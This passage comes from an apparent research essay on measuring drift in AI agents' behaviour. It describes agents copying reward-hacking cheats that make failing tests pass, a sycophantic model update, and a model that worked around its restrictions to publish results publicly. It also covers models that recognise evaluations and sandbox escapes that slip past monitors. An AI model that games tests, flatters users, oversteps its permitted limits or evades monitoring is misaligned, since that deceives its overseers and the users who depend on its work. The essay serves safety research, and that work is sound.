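| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 53% |

One planted cheat raises the cheating rate by 77 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 41 for GPT-5.6 Terra. But without a planted cheat, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheat, compared with 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents, so a team of four GPT-4.1 agents is less likely to produce a first cheat. If a single cheat is enough to expose the whole team, about 33% of GPT-4.1 agents would cheat in the next round, compared with 39% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents, so the more susceptible model would cheat slightly less. The difference between 9% and 17% is only about six agents out of 78, so these numbers illustrate how a ranking can reverse but are not evidence that this one does.

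How the models rank also depends on the type of cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing one. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found almost the reverse with earlier models. They trained small models in a way that led them to cheat, then showed the code those models wrote to other agents. After seeing five examples of a file that makes failed tests appear to pass, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. With a different trick, which ends the tests early and reports success, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in only 15% of cases.

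Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents after the original cheater had left. On most tasks, cheating gradually became less common as honest solutions accumulated. On hard problems, cheating sometimes persisted, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the early-exit trick became more common along the chain as agents added more persuasive justifications to the code. A test that planted only the first agent's code would have missed that increase.

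In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewing agent rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. A shared record also influences every agent that reads it in the same way, so its effects on different agents are correlated.

Whether these effects last depends on what the agents carry forward. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Notes had much stronger effects in *The Memory Trap*, where they often contained a general permission. An agent that cheats once may therefore have little effect on its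 successor, unless its notes state the cheat as a rule or later agents read a record that contains the cheat.

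## Evidence from deployment at scale

A laboratory can put an agent through hundreds or perhaps thousands of histories. A popular assistant may have millions of users, each of whom gives it a different history. Showing that ordinary use never does as much damage as an adversary's notes therefore requires ruling out even a single exception among those millions.

### A one-in-a-million history

Suppose that one office history in a million leads the accounts assistant to pay most invoices without asking, and that ten million offices use it. The expected number of such histories is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10. If the histories are independent, the chance of at least one is

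1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

A company that tried 1,000 histories before release would have had a 0.1% chance of seeing one, and would have needed to try about three million for a 95% chance.

Real histories are not fully independent. If offices come in groups of 1,000 that share a faulty supplier database, they may all go wrong together. The expected number affected is still 10, but there is about a 1% chance that a whole group is affected and a 99% chance that no office is. The company would probably see nothing for years and conclude that the problem doesn't exist.

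The ceiling inequality holds however many people use the agent, because it covers every history in the adversary's set. But an incomplete search is riskier at scale, because users try far more histories than any tester. How much riskier depends on how widely drift varies. The table returns to the accumulation example, with 1,000 pushes per office and a seeded memory that raises the rate of unconfirmed payments from 1% to about 7%.

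| Correlation between pushes | Highest rate among ten million offices | Offices that drift further than the seeded memory moves the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 5% | probably none |
| 0.01 | about 70% | about 280,000 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | about 2.6 million |

If the pushes are independent, the seeded memory remains a good practical ceiling even for ten million offices, but a correlation of only 0.01 between pushes makes it fail in nearly 3% of them. These figures assume that the totals follow a normal distribution, which is least reliable for the most extreme values.

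Some histories that an adversary can construct will not arise by accident at any scale of deployment. For example, a particular string of 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A tester who finds a damaging history still needs to know whether its natural frequency is closer to one in a million or to 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such frequencies without waiting for the behaviour to appear. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's response to it shows the behaviour. If 2 of 100 responses to the same query show it, the estimate is 2%. Sampling one response per query shows only whether the behaviour occurred, but elicitation probabilities also show which queries came close to producing it.

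Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln Q by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. If Q is the probability threshold, −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor for each further tenfold drop in frequency, two more steps bring it to 3.9, so one query in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability above about 2%. If the tester had collected only one response per query, the behaviour would almost certainly not have appeared in the test.

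The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models in their main comparison, 72% of forecasts were within that range. About a third of those forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk.

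The researchers also tested their forecasts without an attacker. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various personalities and ordinary jobs, in sales or medicine for example. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test sample had made that option the more likely one, the average error was 14 points.

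Jones and colleagues forecast for at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested, and they assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They suggest meeting this assumption by using past queries or a small trial release, but note that a trial doesn't account for changes over time.

For agents with memory, the concern is change over time. A company could treat each customer's notes folder as a query, and the assistant's rate of unconfirmed payments with that folder as the query's elicitation probability. From 10,000 folders that are one month old, it could forecast the highest rate among ten million folders of the same age. The forecast wouldn't cover month six, when the folders will contain notes that no folder contained in month one, so the company would have to repeat it as the folders age.

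An adversarial search can miss failures too, and Jones and colleagues point out that it can find failures too rare to occur in practice. A forecast from ordinary histories gives these failures little weight, but it needs a sample large and typical enough to show how the tail of the distribution behaves. The two methods fail for different reasons, so it makes sense for a company to use both.

### A model update that learned from users' approval

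Companies have described a few changes in model behaviour that happened without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

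The change was in the model's weights, which OpenAI had retrained with several additions, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each addition had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Stored memories about a user also increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that they did so generally.

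Nobody was trying to make the model sycophantic, so the change was natural in that sense. But it came through retraining, whereas the accounts assistant changes through its own notes. The case is closest to the accumulation argument, because a single thumbs-up has almost no influence, but millions of ratings from people who slightly prefer agreement all push the model in the same direction.

Adversarial testing had not flagged the problem. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test before deployment specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried it liked it. The user trial also missed the change, even though it involved ordinary use. It measured whether users approved of the model, and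 the pursuit of their approval was part of the problem.

OpenAI tested for the wrong outcome and had no worst-case figure for sycophancy that ordinary use could exceed, so the episode is not a counterexample to the ceiling argument. We can't infer from one case how often such changes occur, or whether a model that was harder to manipulate would have changed less. The case was also unusually visible, because the update reached ChatGPT's users within two days and many of them could notice the same thing. An assistant that slowly stopped asking questions in one office would be much less likely to appear in a public report.

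### Long conversations and long tasks

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged another kind of change, which occurs within a single conversation. The company wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

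The model's weights don't change, and the effect doesn't require persistent memory, so it counts as value drift only if something carries over, such as a saved note. Even then, the model may have followed its training less closely over a long text without acquiring new values.

OpenAI doesn't say whether adversarial tests had found the weakness, and it gives no failure rate. An attacker could presumably exploit it by prolonging a conversation, so a worst-case test with hundreds of messages might have revealed it, while a test of single prompts could not. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem exists, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. The following year, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) announced updates for a related difficulty, cases in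 which signs of risk emerge gradually.

The most informative case for prediction is a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed failures that its existing tests had missed. In one, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions asked for them to be published on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and published the results on the website. OpenAI paused access to the model.

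These failures may not be drift either. The company gives no before-and-after measurement, and it attributes part of the problem to the model's poor memory for instructions during long tasks. Training the model to remember those instructions helped it stay aligned for longer.

But OpenAI then turned the failures into adversarial tests, and found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because OpenAI changed the model and both results improved. It suggests that a worst-case test can predict natural behaviour well when it is built from natural failures, which fits Vaid's finding that agents copied other agents' cheats far more often than cheats written by an experimenter. However, OpenAI gives no figures and introduced new monitoring at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much of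 the improvement came from the model itself. The tests were also written after the failures, so they didn't predict this model's behaviour, though a company could use them to check its next model.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when tested as when deployed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

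Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it. But if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, seeded drift can look much smaller than it is. Suppose planted notes raise the accounts assistant's rate of unconfirmed payments from 1% to 41% when it takes the invoices to be real, but only to 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of cases, the measured rate is

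0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 41% ≈ 6.4%.

The tester would report a drift of 5.4 percentage points, although the same notes would cause a drift of 40 points in use. If an ordinary history moved the assistant by 20 points, that drift would be almost four times the reported ceiling. In the earlier inequality for natural drift, this error is part of t, the difference between behaviour in a test and in use.

If the assistant's suspicion of a test lowered the rate by the same amount before and after the notes, the measured drift would still be correct. Suspicion would distort the ceiling only if it weakened the effect of the notes themselves. That is plausible for seeded memories, because half a dozen notes that all praise speed, followed by a suspicious payment, look like a test. Notes that built up over six months of real work would give the assistant fewer clues that it was being tested. A tester could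 therefore underestimate induced drift by more than natural drift, and the ceiling would appear lower than it is.

The error can also go the other way. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note that a model may behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Seeded drift would then look too large, making the ceiling looser but still valid. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. In separate tests for sabotage of safety research, AISI found that every model it examined could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked.

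It is less clear how much this ability changes behaviour when nobody asks. Anthropic had a judge model review readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during safety audits. In 43% of transcripts, the judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company says little or nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites conflicting findings from researchers who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and from others who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test.

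Nobody seems to have shown that test recognition hides drift caused by memories. In the closest experiment, Kaplan induced drift in two small models by training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then compared their answers to questions that looked more and less like a test. The models showed no less drift on the most test-like questions than on the others. Kaplan doesn't rule out an effect. The result is only modestly reassuring for frontier agents, because the drift was in the weights rather than caused by memories, and larger models are better at recognising tests.

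The same experiment found another way for a test to miss drift. When one model was allowed to reason before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A company that tests its assistant with reasoning on, then switches reasoning off to save money, could see drift that didn't show up in testing.

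A direct experiment on recognition would need to run the accounts assistant with and without planted notes, both on invoices that look real and on invoices that look like a test. If the notes have a larger effect on the realistic invoices, the ordinary test underestimates drift by the difference between the two effects.

### Evaluating whole trajectories

A single measurement before release is less informative when agents are deployed at scale, work on long tasks and can recognise tests. This strengthens the case Pacchiardi and colleagues make in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* for following an agent over time. They treat benign drift and adversarial steering as two routes to the same failures. They ask evaluators to map the behaviours an agent can reach and how likely ordinary use is to lead to them, and to forecast where a particular deployed agent is heading, early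 enough to intervene.

To make the forecasts, they would train a monitor on records from their multi-session test environments. The monitor would take an agent's current state and upcoming work and predict how the agent will behave afterwards. For the accounts assistant, it might read the notes in March and estimate the rate of unconfirmed payments in June.

Unlike a test of a frozen model, long simulated runs can include changes that accumulate slowly and some of the causal history that Mallen argues a synthetic memory bank lacks. But Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that testing an agent after every change is infeasible when each user's copy learns separately. Even a large set of test runs can't rule out rare failures. If 1,000 simulated offices all turn out well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 30,000 failures across ten million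 offices.

Forecasts may also have a short range if the agent's behaviour is chaotic. If the difference between two nearly identical assistants doubled every 50 interactions, for example, measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about 166 interactions. Every test run might also settle into the same stable habit, such as nearly always asking, even if others exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that one pair of diverging runs can demonstrate chaos, and one run can reveal another stable habit, but no finite set of runs can prove that neither exists elsewhere.

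They leave open how serious these obstacles are for current agents and recommend studying systems already in use to find out. Developers could also make agents easier to predict. For example, they could update memory with a rule that brings different states closer together over time, which would act like the pull in the accumulation model, or limit how much an agent can learn before someone checks it.

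An agent in a simulated office may notice that it is in one. Monitoring real use avoids that problem, but monitors can miss what an agent does. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI had told the model to escape, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would hide natural drift. It does mean that a lack of alerts is weaker evidence of stable behaviour than it used to be.
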